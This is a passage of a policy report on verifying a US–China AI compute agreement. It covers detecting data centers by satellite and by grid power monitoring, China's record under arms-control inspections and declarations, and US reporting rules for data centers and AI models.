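Epoch AI knew where to look for the Horinger data center. Construction began in October 2023 after an official ceremony, and the first building was running by June 2025. A new site of this size is therefore visible from space for more than a year before it can be used to train AI models, but someone has to notice it among China's other construction sites.

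Epoch AI's catalog of AI data centers shows how much a small research group can find from public sources. Epoch AI estimated that the catalog covered 15 percent of the world's AI compute in November 2025, a figure quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* and also used by Koopmanschap and Barten. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* listed 75 sites in August 2026. The catalog has since grown to 96 sites, and on December 3 Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46 percent, with a range of 30 to 79 percent.

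The other 54 percent isn't necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI looks mainly for large, recent data centers, and smaller ones may be easy to find. The 46 percent also doesn't show how well the group could find data centers that a government wanted to hide, because it finds most sites through announcements, news reports and existing databases. Most of the sites it has found are in the United States, and it gives no separate coverage figure for China.

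Epoch AI sometimes finds a building by searching images. After reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers looked for freshly cleared land there and recognized the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They look for a combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Substations are less obvious in China because they are often inside a building.

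The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* argues that ordinary satellite images work well for tracking known sites but poorly for finding new ones. Clouds can block the view, and recent detailed images cost hundreds or thousands of dollars each. A government with its own satellites would have fewer of these problems. Heat-sensing satellites may also help. One launched in March 2026 can distinguish details as small as 3.5 meters, which might be enough to show waste heat from individual buildings.

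Satellite images can also reveal exaggerated claims. In April 2025 the developer of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, said the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. If an agreement froze each country's compute at the declared level, similar images could expose a Chinese declaration that counted unfinished buildings as working data centers.

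### The 10-megawatt limit

Satellites are the main reason why Koopmanschap and Barten expect outsiders to find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts. Smaller data centers need less distinctive cooling:

| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from above | Time for 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for such a small building | 3 days |
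| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 1 month |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months |

This limit comes from a single analysis, which tested a program for recognizing data centers. The program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Searching a whole country is harder than recognizing known data centers. If the program wrongly flagged 1 percent of a million other large buildings, analysts would have 10,000 false alarms to check.

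Because the limit depends on power, the same amount of compute is easier to find when it runs on less efficient chips. At Horinger's ratio, 10 megawatts supports about 4,800 H100-equivalents, half the usual figure. If Chinese chips become more efficient, more compute will fit below the limit.

Whether satellite detection is good enough depends on the agreement's limit on training runs. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need almost ten months for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, so satellites would help detect single sites that could finish such a run sooner. But sites far too small to recognize from space could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴. Even a 10²⁶ limit becomes harder to enforce if a developer can divide one run among many small sites.

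### Looking for chips in the electricity grid

Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, asks whether monitoring the electricity grid could reveal those small sites. The paper starts with 16 H100s, the largest group that could go unregistered under the draft treaty. Parshall estimates that their servers draw about 16 kilowatts, or 26 with cooling, which is about what 20 American households use on average.

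Utilities can measure this load at the customer's own meter or at the feeder, the line that carries power from a local substation to a group of customers. The electricity entering a feeder should equal what the customers' meters record plus a small loss, so an unexplained remainder suggests an unmetered load. In measurements from the Caltech campus, this comparison removed enough of the background for a 26-kilowatt load to stand out when it switched on, even during the day.

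A group of chips is easier to find if it has its own electricity meter. Most businesses use much less power at night, while chips in a long training run work around the clock. Survey data suggest that only about 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States use more than 25 kilowatts on average. In a sample of 796 buildings averaging more than 50 kilowatts, only six had a nearly constant load. Inspectors could visit every building with a load that steady.

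Utilities have found loads of this size before. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing electricity at thousands of sites, each using perhaps 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility compared feeder readings with customer meter readings and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

The harder case is a group of chips that shares a meter with a much larger user, such as a factory. The meter then can't identify the chips, but it can show which sites are large enough to hide them. Parshall counts about 235,000 such sites in the United States for a group of 16 chips and asks how many random inspections would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one group within two years. When the hidden groups are only a small share of the possible sites, the answer is roughly:

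inspections ≈ 3 × possible sites ÷ hidden groups

A training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 131 groups working for two years. Three times 235,000 divided by 131 is about 5,400 inspections, or 2,700 a year, close to Parshall's more exact result:

| Training run (operations) | Groups of 16 chips needed | Inspections a year | Inspections a year in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,000 | 40,000 |
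| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2,600 | 6,700 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 270 | 800 |

The worst case allows for small groups inside much larger sites. For comparison, the American workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

Larger runs are easier to catch because they need more hiding places, and inspectors only have to find one. A very strict agreement, which would also cover small runs, would therefore be harder to enforce. A run of 10²⁴ operations would need only two groups of 16 chips, and inspectors would have to make about 90,000 visits a year to have the same chance of finding one.

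These numbers also depend on inspectors always recognizing hidden chips when they visit the right site. If inspectors recognized the chips only half the time, they would need about twice as many visits. The paper doesn't cover declared data centers, which other inspectors would check, or sites that generate power off the grid. Its most important assumption for an international agreement is that the inspectors can trust the meters and the grid data.

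### Who could use China's meter data?

Chinese officials could do much of this check themselves. State-owned companies run the grid and hold the meter data, so Beijing wouldn't have to persuade thousands of private utilities to cooperate. It could list every customer with a high, steady load, cross off the data centers on MIIT's register, and inspect the rest. The registration threshold is about ten times the load Parshall studied, so unregistered sites above it should be easier to find. It is unclear whether any Chinese agency compares meter data with the register in this way.

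In 2021 Jiangsu's communications regulator searched the province for cryptocurrency mines, which, like AI data centers, run computers day and night. According to a report that Parshall cites, the mines used 260,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day, an average of about 11 megawatts across the province. One data center with 10,000 H100s would draw about as much.

The American inspection numbers don't apply directly to China. Industry uses a much larger share of the electricity in China, so the country probably has more big sites where a small group of chips would go unnoticed. If it had three times as many such sites as the United States, catching a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 8,000 inspections a year instead of 2,600. That still seems manageable for a government that already sends energy inspectors to data centers.

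The United States cannot check power use in China unless China shares the data. Satellites work without the other country's permission, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that power monitoring needs the utility's cooperation. This largely explains why researchers disagree about the value of power monitoring. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use would reveal a secret site with 5,000 H100s, because the site would draw only 6 megawatts, about as much as 5,500 American homes. Parshall thinks much smaller loads are detectable, but only with readings from the local grid.

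Even if Beijing handed over the electricity data, Washington couldn't simply trust it, for the same reason it couldn't trust the monitoring platforms. If a company falsified its own readings, a mismatch with the readings from its feeder line would expose it. But Beijing could order the state grid companies to change the readings at every level.

Foreign meters at some substations would make it harder for China to falsify customers' readings, because those readings would have to add up to a total that China couldn't change. Beijing would probably refuse to share readings for the whole country, since they would also reveal the activity of factories and military bases. It might be more willing to accept a narrower exchange. If satellite images showed a suspicious building, the United States could ask for readings from the feeder that supplies it and install its own meter there. The readings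 could show whether the building used as much power as a large data center, though other industries also use a lot of power around the clock. This exchange wouldn't help find sites that nobody suspected.

### Does the hub policy make hidden sites stand out?

China's hub policy shows outsiders where to expect large data centers. If a building with 100 megawatts of cooling appeared in a province with no announced AI projects, foreign analysts would have good reason to ask about it. Cottier and Bye searched the major hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger: the VNET campus in Ulanqab and another Huawei campus in Wuhu.

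But a site outside the hubs isn't necessarily suspicious. *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*, a Tom's Hardware article citing Bloomberg, reports that most of the 39 centers were planned for Xinjiang and Qinghai, which have no hub. Local authorities had approved the construction, even though the US restricted exports of the chips. Beijing could therefore know about a large site outside the hubs that contains chips it would rather not declare.

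The policy can make an undeclared data center inside a hub harder to notice. People's Daily's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026) describes cranes and new data centers across Ulanqab, and says Inner Mongolia's computing capacity nearly quadrupled in less than two years, to 363,000 PFLOPS by August 2026. An undeclared data center there would look like its neighbors. Analysts could compare the buildings in their images with China's declaration, but only if it gave each building's address.

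The policy makes little difference to how easily outsiders could find small sites. A server room with 1,000 H100s looks much the same in Inner Mongolia as in a province without a hub, and satellites probably wouldn't identify it in either.

Publicity from the building boom also helps outsiders find data centers. According to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026), the energy company Envision announced in August that its Ulanqab campus had opened, with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts. Cottier and Bye don't list it among the sites likely to match Horinger, so either little of that capacity was running or their search missed it. Because Envision advertised the campus, outsiders know to look for it in satellite images, which could help settle the question. Under an agreement that limited compute, Chinese companies and local governments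 would have less reason to advertise new data centers, and foreign analysts would lose some of their best leads.

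## How has China behaved under weapons declarations and inspections?

China has received more international inspections of its chemical industry than any other country, but it has never published how many nuclear warheads it has. Under a compute agreement, foreign governments would depend on what Beijing declared and where it let inspectors go, because they could find only some of China's data centers on their own.

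### Chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and applies the same rules to every member. Members must declare any chemical weapons they have, any factories that made them, and many civilian chemical plants. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague sends its own inspectors to check the declarations.

The rules cover many ordinary industrial plants. With a few exceptions, a state must declare any plant that made more than 200 tonnes of organic chemicals in the previous year, even if none of them is on the convention's lists of dangerous substances. The threshold is 30 tonnes for an organic chemical that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. Like China's 100-rack rule for data centers, these thresholds are based on size, regardless of the owner's intent.

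China declared former chemical weapons factories but no stockpile. The OPCW has since confirmed that all the factories its members declared have been destroyed or converted. So China has disclosed military facilities at least once, though only ones it had given up.

The civilian record is much longer. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), from China's State Council Information Office, reports 701 OPCW inspections by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs puts the total at 710 by March 2025. These are Chinese figures, but the OPCW can check them against its own records, so Beijing would gain little by inventing them.

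The 508 industry inspections average about 18 a year, roughly 8 percent of the 240 or so that the OPCW has usually planned worldwide. China now makes more than 40 percent of the world's chemicals by value, so its first place in inspections reflects the size of its industry more than unusual openness. Turning inspectors away or delaying them would be stronger evidence of how open China is, but there seems to be no public record of it doing either.

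China (2025) told the OPCW's executive council that it pays more than a fifth of the organization's budget and always submits its declarations on time. China also wants changes, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the country is taking part in a reform to make inspections "more efficient, balanced and sustainable". China is the most inspected member, so it would benefit if "balanced" came to mean more inspections in other countries.

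China's regulations on controlled chemicals require companies to report to the government, and its criminal law punishes people who make or use toxic substances to endanger the public. Hong Kong and Macao have their own rules but send their declarations through Beijing. MIIT, which keeps the national register of data centers, also houses the office that handles the Chemical Weapons Convention. An MIIT vice minister, Zhang Yunming, spoke at a workshop in Shanghai about using AI to help carry out the convention, according to MLex's *China urges global exchanges on emerging tech to bolster chemical weapons convention* (2025). If China ever had to turn its data center register into an international declaration, MIIT would already have experience declaring chemical plants.

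The United States disputes part of this record. In its yearly reports on other countries' compliance with arms control agreements, the State Department has said for several years that it can't certify that China meets its obligations under the convention. It is concerned about research at Chinese military institutions on toxins and on drugs that could incapacitate people. China replies that it strictly fulfills its obligations.

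The 508 industry inspections can't settle this dispute, because the research would take place in military laboratories, not in the plants that inspectors routinely visit. The convention also lets any member request a "challenge inspection" at a site it finds suspicious, whether or not the site has been declared. No state requested one in the convention's first quarter-century, so the strongest available check was not used to test the American allegation in that period.

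### The weapons Japan left behind

China is also affected by another country's chemical weapons declaration. Japanese troops abandoned large numbers of chemical weapons in China at the end of the Second World War, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says they have been found in more than 120 places. The convention requires Japan to pay for their destruction and supply the experts and equipment.

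China's State Council Information Office complains that the destruction of Japan's abandoned chemical weapons has missed four deadlines, and that Japan still hasn't given comprehensive, detailed and accurate information on where they are. It wants the OPCW to step up verification. These are demands for a correct and complete declaration, much like those an American negotiator might make about chips. They are weak evidence of how China would respond to such demands itself, because here Japan has to meet them. But the abandoned weapons have brought inspectors to China, and probably account for many of the 193 inspections that weren't at industrial sites.

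### Nuclear sites that China chooses

Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, which means that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that none of it goes into weapons. The treaty's five recognized nuclear powers (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) don't have to accept safeguards, but all of them have volunteered some civilian sites for safeguards.

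China was the last of the five to make the offer, in 1985. It surprised delegates at the IAEA's annual conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*. The resulting agreement took effect in 1989. Its text, in the IAEA's *Acuerdo concertado el 20 de septiembre de 1988* (1989), sets out the procedure:

1. China gives the IAEA a list of civilian facilities. It can add or remove facilities as it sees fit.
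2. The IAEA chooses the facilities on the list that it wants to inspect.
3. China keeps accounts of the nuclear material at those facilities, and the IAEA checks them with its own measurements.
4. China can take material out of the arrangement by notifying the IAEA, which then stops checking it.

China can also reject individual inspectors, although the IAEA's board can take up the matter if repeated refusals obstruct inspections. Inspectors may have to study especially sensitive design information in China instead of taking it to Vienna. The IAEA needs China's consent to publish even a summary of the material under safeguards. Either side can end the agreement with six months' notice.

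This procedure can show that China's accounts are correct for the chosen sites, but not that the list is complete. It wasn't meant to show that, since China is known to have other nuclear material in its weapons. The IAEA therefore limits its yearly conclusion to material "in selected facilities".

The IAEA selects very few. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), says China has offered 30 facilities, including several types of reactor and a uranium enrichment plant. Hiroshima Prefecture (2026), which publishes an annual survey of nuclear disarmament, takes the following figures for 2024 from the IAEA:

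| State | Facilities under safeguards | Type |
|---|---|---|
| China | 2 | Power reactor, enrichment plant |
| France | 3 | Fuel plant, reprocessing plant, enrichment plant |
| Russia | 1 | Storage site |
| United Kingdom | 3 | Enrichment plant, two storage sites |
| United States | 1 | Storage site |

Argentina, which has no nuclear weapons, had 34 facilities under safeguards in 2019, according to the IAEA's *The Annual Report for 2019* (2020). China had three that year and now has two, because a research reactor is no longer under safeguards. ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA does full-scope review of China's nuclear facilities* (2025) reports that China was operating 59 power reactors by mid-2025, so the IAEA was checking one of the 59.

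The IAEA chooses not to inspect 28 of the 30 facilities on China's list, so the low number isn't evidence that China refuses inspections. The agency has a limited budget and little reason to check that a country with nuclear weapons isn't secretly making them from civilian fuel. Inspectors under a compute agreement, however, would want to visit many sites, and a list that China could shorten at will would be of little use to them.

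At least one nuclear power also appears to have used its right under the safeguards agreements to withdraw material. Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT* (2024) quotes the IAEA as finding no withdrawals in 2022 from the selected facilities in France, Russia and the United Kingdom. The IAEA's statement for all five powers allowed for withdrawals, so China, the United States or both had presumably made some. With chips, the same right would let a state declare a cluster and later move it to a secret project.

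China has also signed an Additional Protocol, a second agreement that gives the IAEA more information about a country's nuclear activities. In 2002, it became the first state with nuclear weapons to bring one into force. The most useful part of the standard protocol is "complementary access", which lets inspectors go beyond the usual sites to look for undeclared activity. But Hiroshima Prefecture notes that China's version leaves this out. Russia's version also omits it, the French and British protocols include a limited form, and the American one is close to what states without nuclear weapons accept.

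The IAEA doesn't publish how often it inspects the nuclear powers, but France and the United Kingdom release their own figures (10 visits in France in 2024, and 37 inspections in the latest British report). China doesn't seem to, although it publicizes the exact number of chemical inspections it has received.

### The plutonium reports that stopped

Since the late 1990s, nine countries have had a voluntary arrangement to report their civilian plutonium holdings to the IAEA each year. Plutonium can fuel reactors or bombs, so the reports help outsiders judge how much material a country could turn into weapons. The arrangement is the closest nuclear precedent for reporting a country's total compute.

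China last reported its civilian plutonium to the IAEA for the end of 2016, when it had 40.9 kilograms. As of March 2026, it had not reported for any year from 2017 to 2024, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026). The other eight participating countries all reported for 2024. The United States skipped its report for 2023 but included some of the missing figures in its next one.

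China had declared enough civilian plutonium for about five bombs, based on the IAEA's figure of roughly 8 kilograms per bomb. The other countries' stocks came to about 379 tonnes at the end of 2024, more than 9,000 times as much.

The timing makes the silence suspicious. In late 2017 China began building a large fast reactor in Fujian province, which it describes as civilian. Reactors of this type can produce plutonium well suited to weapons. China stopped reporting just before such projects could have made its figures more revealing, and it has apparently never explained why. The reason may be military secrecy, or officials may have seen no benefit in continuing. China broke no rule by stopping, because the arrangement isn't binding.

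China could also stop publishing its compute totals. Officials announce them every few months because the figures show progress, but nothing would stop Beijing from ending the announcements if foreign governments began using the totals in negotiations as a measure of strategic strength.

### Listening for nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 isn't in force, partly because China and the United States have signed but not ratified it. But its monitoring stations around the world already measure ground vibrations, very low-pitched sounds and radioactive particles, and send the data to the treaty organization in Vienna.

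China agreed to host 11 stations and a laboratory. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports that China has built all of them except a sound station in Beijing, which still has no site. The treaty organization also has to certify that each station meets the technical standards, and six of the 11 have passed. The first was certified in December 2016, twenty years after China signed the treaty, and the latest in August 2025. Certification of stations in Xi'an and Shanghai began two months later.

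Although this is slow, it means China lets an international body collect data on Chinese territory that could help reveal China's military activity. The risk to China is limited because stations in neighboring countries would also record a large explosion, and the stations in China record other countries' tests.

The American allegations concern explosions too small for the network to identify. Since 2020 the State Department has questioned whether activity at Lop Nur, China's test site in Xinjiang, is consistent with a complete halt to testing. It also accused China of blocking data from monitoring stations in China. The treaty organization said the data had been interrupted from 2018 but had flowed normally since August 2019. In February 2026 a senior American official alleged that China had carried out a small nuclear test on June 22, 2020. The treaty organization said the vibrations its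 stations recorded that day were too weak to show what had caused them.

In its April 2026 report, China says it has kept to its halt on nuclear testing and done nothing contrary to the treaty. Inspectors could look for evidence at Lop Nur, but the treaty allows such visits only once it is in force. The public evidence is not yet enough to show whether China's account is true.

### A number China won't give

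China's stated policy is not to disclose how many warheads it has. Its State Council Information Office argues that nuclear transparency should be voluntary and take account of each country's security. The office considers openness about intentions more useful than openness about numbers, and cites China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first as the best example. In *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* (2025), Rust, an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, writes that detailed transparency about the arsenal "was never likely".

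China has a military reason for this. Outside analysts estimated its arsenal at about 600 warheads in 2025, while the United States and Russia each had several thousand. A smaller force is safer if an enemy doesn't know exactly how many weapons it has or where they are. China also refuses to join three-way disarmament talks with the United States and Russia. It says such talks are not fair, reasonable or realistic while the other two have much larger arsenals, and it wants them to make deep cuts first.

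Other nuclear powers are secretive too. Russia doesn't publish its warhead total, and the United Kingdom stopped giving figures for its operational stockpile in 2021. The United States has released its total in some years and withheld it in others.

China does reveal some military information when it can choose what and when:

- It has an agreement with Russia on advance notice of missile launches, and it also notified the United States before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024.
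- It showed land-, sea- and air-based nuclear missiles together for the first time at a parade in September 2025.
- In March 2026 it took diplomats from nearly 20 countries to a nuclear plant in Chongqing that it had abandoned when the plant was 85 percent finished.
- It has reported its military spending to the United Nations every year since 2007.

None of these lets outsiders count warheads. The launch notices are the most relevant to AI, because a duty to announce large training runs would work similarly. A notice reveals one event, not the size of the force. Other countries can see a missile launch for themselves, so a false or missing notice would soon embarrass the sender, but they probably couldn't see a training run.

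China's position on verification research is more encouraging. It supports a group of scientific experts on how to verify nuclear disarmament, and says it has long studied the methods. But it also says that states shouldn't develop verification measures apart from specific treaties, or look for one template that fits them all. China could use the same reasoning to oppose the joint tests of AI monitoring equipment that Daley wants before any agreement exists. Still, its support for the expert group suggests that Chinese scientists might be allowed to take part.

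### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1975 has no inspectors. Its members have agreed to fill in forms each year about their high-security laboratories, vaccine plants and any past weapons programs, but nobody checks the answers. Members can choose to publish their forms. China submits its forms every year but apparently lets only other members read them.

The State Department objects that the forms have never mentioned a biological weapons program that it believes China once had. It says it can't tell whether China has fully ended the program, and it is also concerned about more recent research with possible military uses. China's State Council Information Office says China "always fully and rigorously fulfills" its obligations under the convention.

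China's white paper calls for a binding protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention with an effective verification system. On paper, this is the opposite of its position on warheads. The position has required little of China so far, since the United States rejected a draft protocol in 2001 and members haven't agreed on another. China's support would be more credible if it named the Chinese laboratories it would open, or invited foreign inspectors to one for a trial visit.

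### Does China accept civilian inspections and resist military ones?

The simplest explanation of this record is that China accepts routine inspection of civilian industry under equal international rules but resists revealing its military capacity. The cases fit it unevenly:

| What outsiders would check | Civilian or military | Binding duty? | What China has done | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plants | Civilian | Yes | Accepted more than 500 inspections | Yes |
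| Former chemical weapons factories | Military, closed | Yes | Declared them | Partly |
| Nuclear power and fuel plants | Civilian | Only for sites China lists | Offered 30 sites but no access elsewhere | Partly |
| Civilian plutonium | Civilian, usable in weapons | No | Stopped reporting | No |
| Nuclear tests | Military | Treaty not in force | Hosts stations, six of them certified | No |
| Biological laboratories | Both | No inspections | Submits forms and supports a protocol | Unclear |
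| Nuclear warheads | Military | No | Gives no number | Yes |

China stopped reporting its civilian plutonium but cooperated with the nuclear test monitoring stations, so the distinction between civilian and military activity doesn't explain its behavior well. A better explanation is that China accepts outside checks when they are binding, apply equally to others and don't reveal its current military strength. The chemical inspections meet all three conditions. The plutonium reports weren't binding, and other countries could have used a rising stock to help estimate how many weapons China could build.

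Seven cases are too few to show which condition matters most, particularly since the conditions tend to occur together. Which one matters most is important for AI because a treaty could get China to declare its compute if it mainly responds to binding duties, but China wouldn't sign such a treaty if it mainly protects information about its strength.

China's good record under the chemical convention may also be partly due to which treaties it chose to join. Governments tend to accept treaties they expect to be able to keep. The record is therefore better evidence that China would follow the routine procedures of a compute agreement after joining than that it would join one.

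The American allegations mostly concern military laboratories, a past weapons program and hidden tests, not false figures for a declared chemical plant. Washington mainly doubts that China's declarations are complete. Hundreds of successful visits to declared sites can't remove that doubt, and visits to declared data centers would have the same limit.

### Is a data center more like a chemical plant or a missile silo?

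Most Chinese data centers resemble chemical plants in that companies own them, MIIT registers those above a certain size, and the same equipment can do harmless or dangerous work. Beijing also evidently doesn't consider the country's total computing power a military secret, since it publishes the figure, unlike its number of warheads, and has set a public target for 2030.

A list of chips by site would be more sensitive than most declarations of chemical plants. It would show the United States how many Nvidia chips China had obtained despite export controls, how far it still depended on them, and which buildings to attack in a war. China also trails the United States in compute, as it does in warheads, so it could use the same argument about fairness. Treasury Secretary Bessent sees the American lead in AI as a defense, which also makes it harder to present chips as ordinary industrial equipment.

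On balance, commercial data centers are closer to the chemical industry, and military clusters are closer to the nuclear arsenal. China would probably be most willing to accept a binding agreement that covered only commercial data centers. This would leave a serious gap, since a single military cluster could be large enough for a forbidden training run. The chemical convention addresses this problem by allowing challenge inspections anywhere, and China accepted that rule. But nobody has used it, so there is no way to know whether China would open a military site if asked.

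China's response would also depend on the type of limit. A freeze at current levels would preserve the American lead, so Beijing would probably object to it as it objects to three-way nuclear talks. An equal ceiling for both countries would be easier for China to defend as fair. China might also want more countries to take part in the negotiations. Its State Council Information Office says rules for military AI should come from a body open to all states, with the United Nations in a central role. The office also opposes barriers that keep countries from using technology for peaceful purposes, so Beijing could ask for looser chip export controls in return for declaring its data centers. Washington would then have to decide whether the declarations justified loosening the controls.

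## Would American compute be as visible as Chinese compute?

Outsiders can see American compute more easily than Chinese compute, but the American government collects less information about its country's compute than the Chinese government does. If the two countries exchanged declarations, China would give up more secrecy, since the United States has little. The United States would first have to build a register of the kind China already has.

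### What anyone can learn about American data centers

Large American data centers usually appear in public records before they open. Listed companies report their spending to investors, developers apply for permits, and utilities argue in public proceedings over who should pay for new power lines. Epoch AI's researchers rely heavily on such records, and most of the sites in their catalog are in the United States.

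Permits for backup generators are especially useful because data centers normally install enough generators to run through a power cut. Suppose a permit lists 50 generators of 3 megawatts each. If ten are spares, the site can draw about 120 megawatts. With a PUE of 1.2, that leaves 100 megawatts for computing equipment, enough for about 77,000 H100s. The permit doesn't show whether the building contains AI chips. The federal Energy Information Administration (EIA) gathers these permit data from agencies in all 50 states, according to a comment letter from State Attorneys General (2026).

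Researchers can also estimate electricity use from outside. Fortune's *Data centers went from 3% of Oregon’s power use to 23%* (2026) reports that a Harvard-led team estimated that 403 American data centers use about 82 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. That is an average of 23 megawatts each.

Even disputes within the government take place in public, where Chinese analysts can read the filings. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) describes a filing in which the Energy Department argued for continuous tracking of whether large projects open, shrink or get cancelled. PJM runs the power grid in 13 states, including Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers.

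This openness has gaps. Developers often ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements or apply for permits through a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name. Small sites leave fewer documents. China isn't completely closed either. Tencent publishes its capital spending, but ByteDance and DeepSeek are private companies and don't have to.

### What Washington knows

The EIA's head, Tristan Abbey, called data centers a part of the economy "that we don't have a lot of visibility into", Kearney reported for Reuters. The main national estimate of their electricity use is in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) model that use from equipment shipments, much as CAICT does for Chinese compute. They expect data centers to use 11.8 percent of American electricity in 2030, with scenarios from 9.5 to 15.3 percent.

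In March 2026 the EIA began voluntary pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies and planned to ask each about at least one data center, including its servers. In April Senator Warren's office (2026) released a letter in which the agency said it planned a mandatory survey.

The EIA proposed a national survey on November 27. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) gives the main terms:

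- It would cover every data center designed for at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment.
- About 1,400 respondents would file once a year, starting in 2027, at a total cost of under $1.2 million.
- The EIA would publish only totals.

One megawatt is enough for about 770 H100s, so the survey would reach most sites covered by an agreement with a threshold of 1,000 H100s. China's registration threshold is a quarter as high. The notice doesn't list the survey questions, so they may not cover chips, and it doesn't specify whether companies must answer.

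In 2024 the EIA used emergency powers to start a similar survey of cryptocurrency mines. It had already identified 137 of them, with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The industry sued, and the agency halted the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received. A Chinese company would be much less likely to stop a national census in court.

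Grid rules are filling some of the gap. *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* (Aton, 2026) reports that PJM wanted a register of large users whose power it could cut during shortages. Federal energy regulators have since approved a rule for utilities to report users of 50 megawatts or more to a large-load register in PJM's region, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). A 50-megawatt site could run about 32,000 H100s. On December 1, Congress passed a bill that would add computing sites to the EIA's annual survey of utilities. A day later, *Permitting bill heads to Trump’s desk as Democrats eye additional reforms* (DiGangi, 2026) reported that the bill was awaiting the president's signature.

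All of these measures concern electricity. Together they could give Washington a good list of large sites within a year or two, but not an inventory of chips.

### The compute reporting rule that Washington dropped

The United States nearly had a reporting requirement similar to a compute declaration. President Biden's October 2023 executive order required the Commerce Department to make companies report large computing clusters, including their location and total computing power, as well as their work on the most capable AI models. In January 2024 the department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing such models.

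That September it proposed a permanent system, set out in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Companies would have reported every quarter on two things:

- training runs above 10²⁶ operations
- clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, with network links faster than 300 gigabits per second

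They would also have reported anything they planned for the next six months. The department would then have sent detailed questions, which they would have had 30 days to answer.

The cluster threshold was far higher than China's registration threshold of 100 standard racks. At FP16, 10²⁰ operations per second is about 101,000 H100s, which would fill roughly 53,000 racks. The department expected at most 15 companies to have anything to report. A company with a cluster just below the threshold would not have had to report the cluster, but it would have had to report a run of 10²⁶ operations, which the cluster could complete in about a month at 40 percent of peak speed.

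The proposal went further than China's register in two ways. It called for advance notice of training runs, and it included the foreign branches of American companies, whereas China's register covers only compute inside China.

President Trump repealed the executive order in January 2025, and the department never finalized the rule. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which predates it by more than 70 years. The act lets the president demand reports from companies and inspect their records and premises, although Congress has to renew these powers periodically. Trump or a later president could therefore use the act to revive the reporting duty.

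The US government has also given up chances to learn more about chips abroad. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that under a Biden-era export rule, data center operators in many countries could have received more chips if they accepted strict reporting duties. The Trump administration abandoned that rule in 2025. In March 2026 it withdrew a draft rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to any country, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The November 2026 rule on remote access is narrower and mainly concerns Chinese customers.

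### The newer AI laws cover models

The newest American AI rules mostly require companies to explain how they manage risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It doesn't require developers to report where their chips are. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties.

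The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The announced commitments concern the companies' internal controls. An auditor could compare a company's training records with its chips, but nothing announced so far requires that. The six don't include Amazon or Microsoft, which own many of the data centers that AI developers use.

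| American measure | Status in early December 2026 | Covers chips, sites or models? |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order | Repealed | Sites, computing power and models |
| 2024 Commerce proposal | Never finalized | Very large clusters and training runs |
| EIA data center survey | Proposed for 2027 | Sites and their energy use |
| Computing sites in the utility survey | Passed by Congress, awaiting signature | Sites |
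| Large-load register in PJM's region | Approved | Sites of 50 megawatts or more |
| Chip export controls | In force | Chips sent abroad |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | In force; from January 2027 | Models and their developers |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Companies' safety controls |

Seven of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a register of where chips are. None of the American measures now in force creates one for chips inside the United States.

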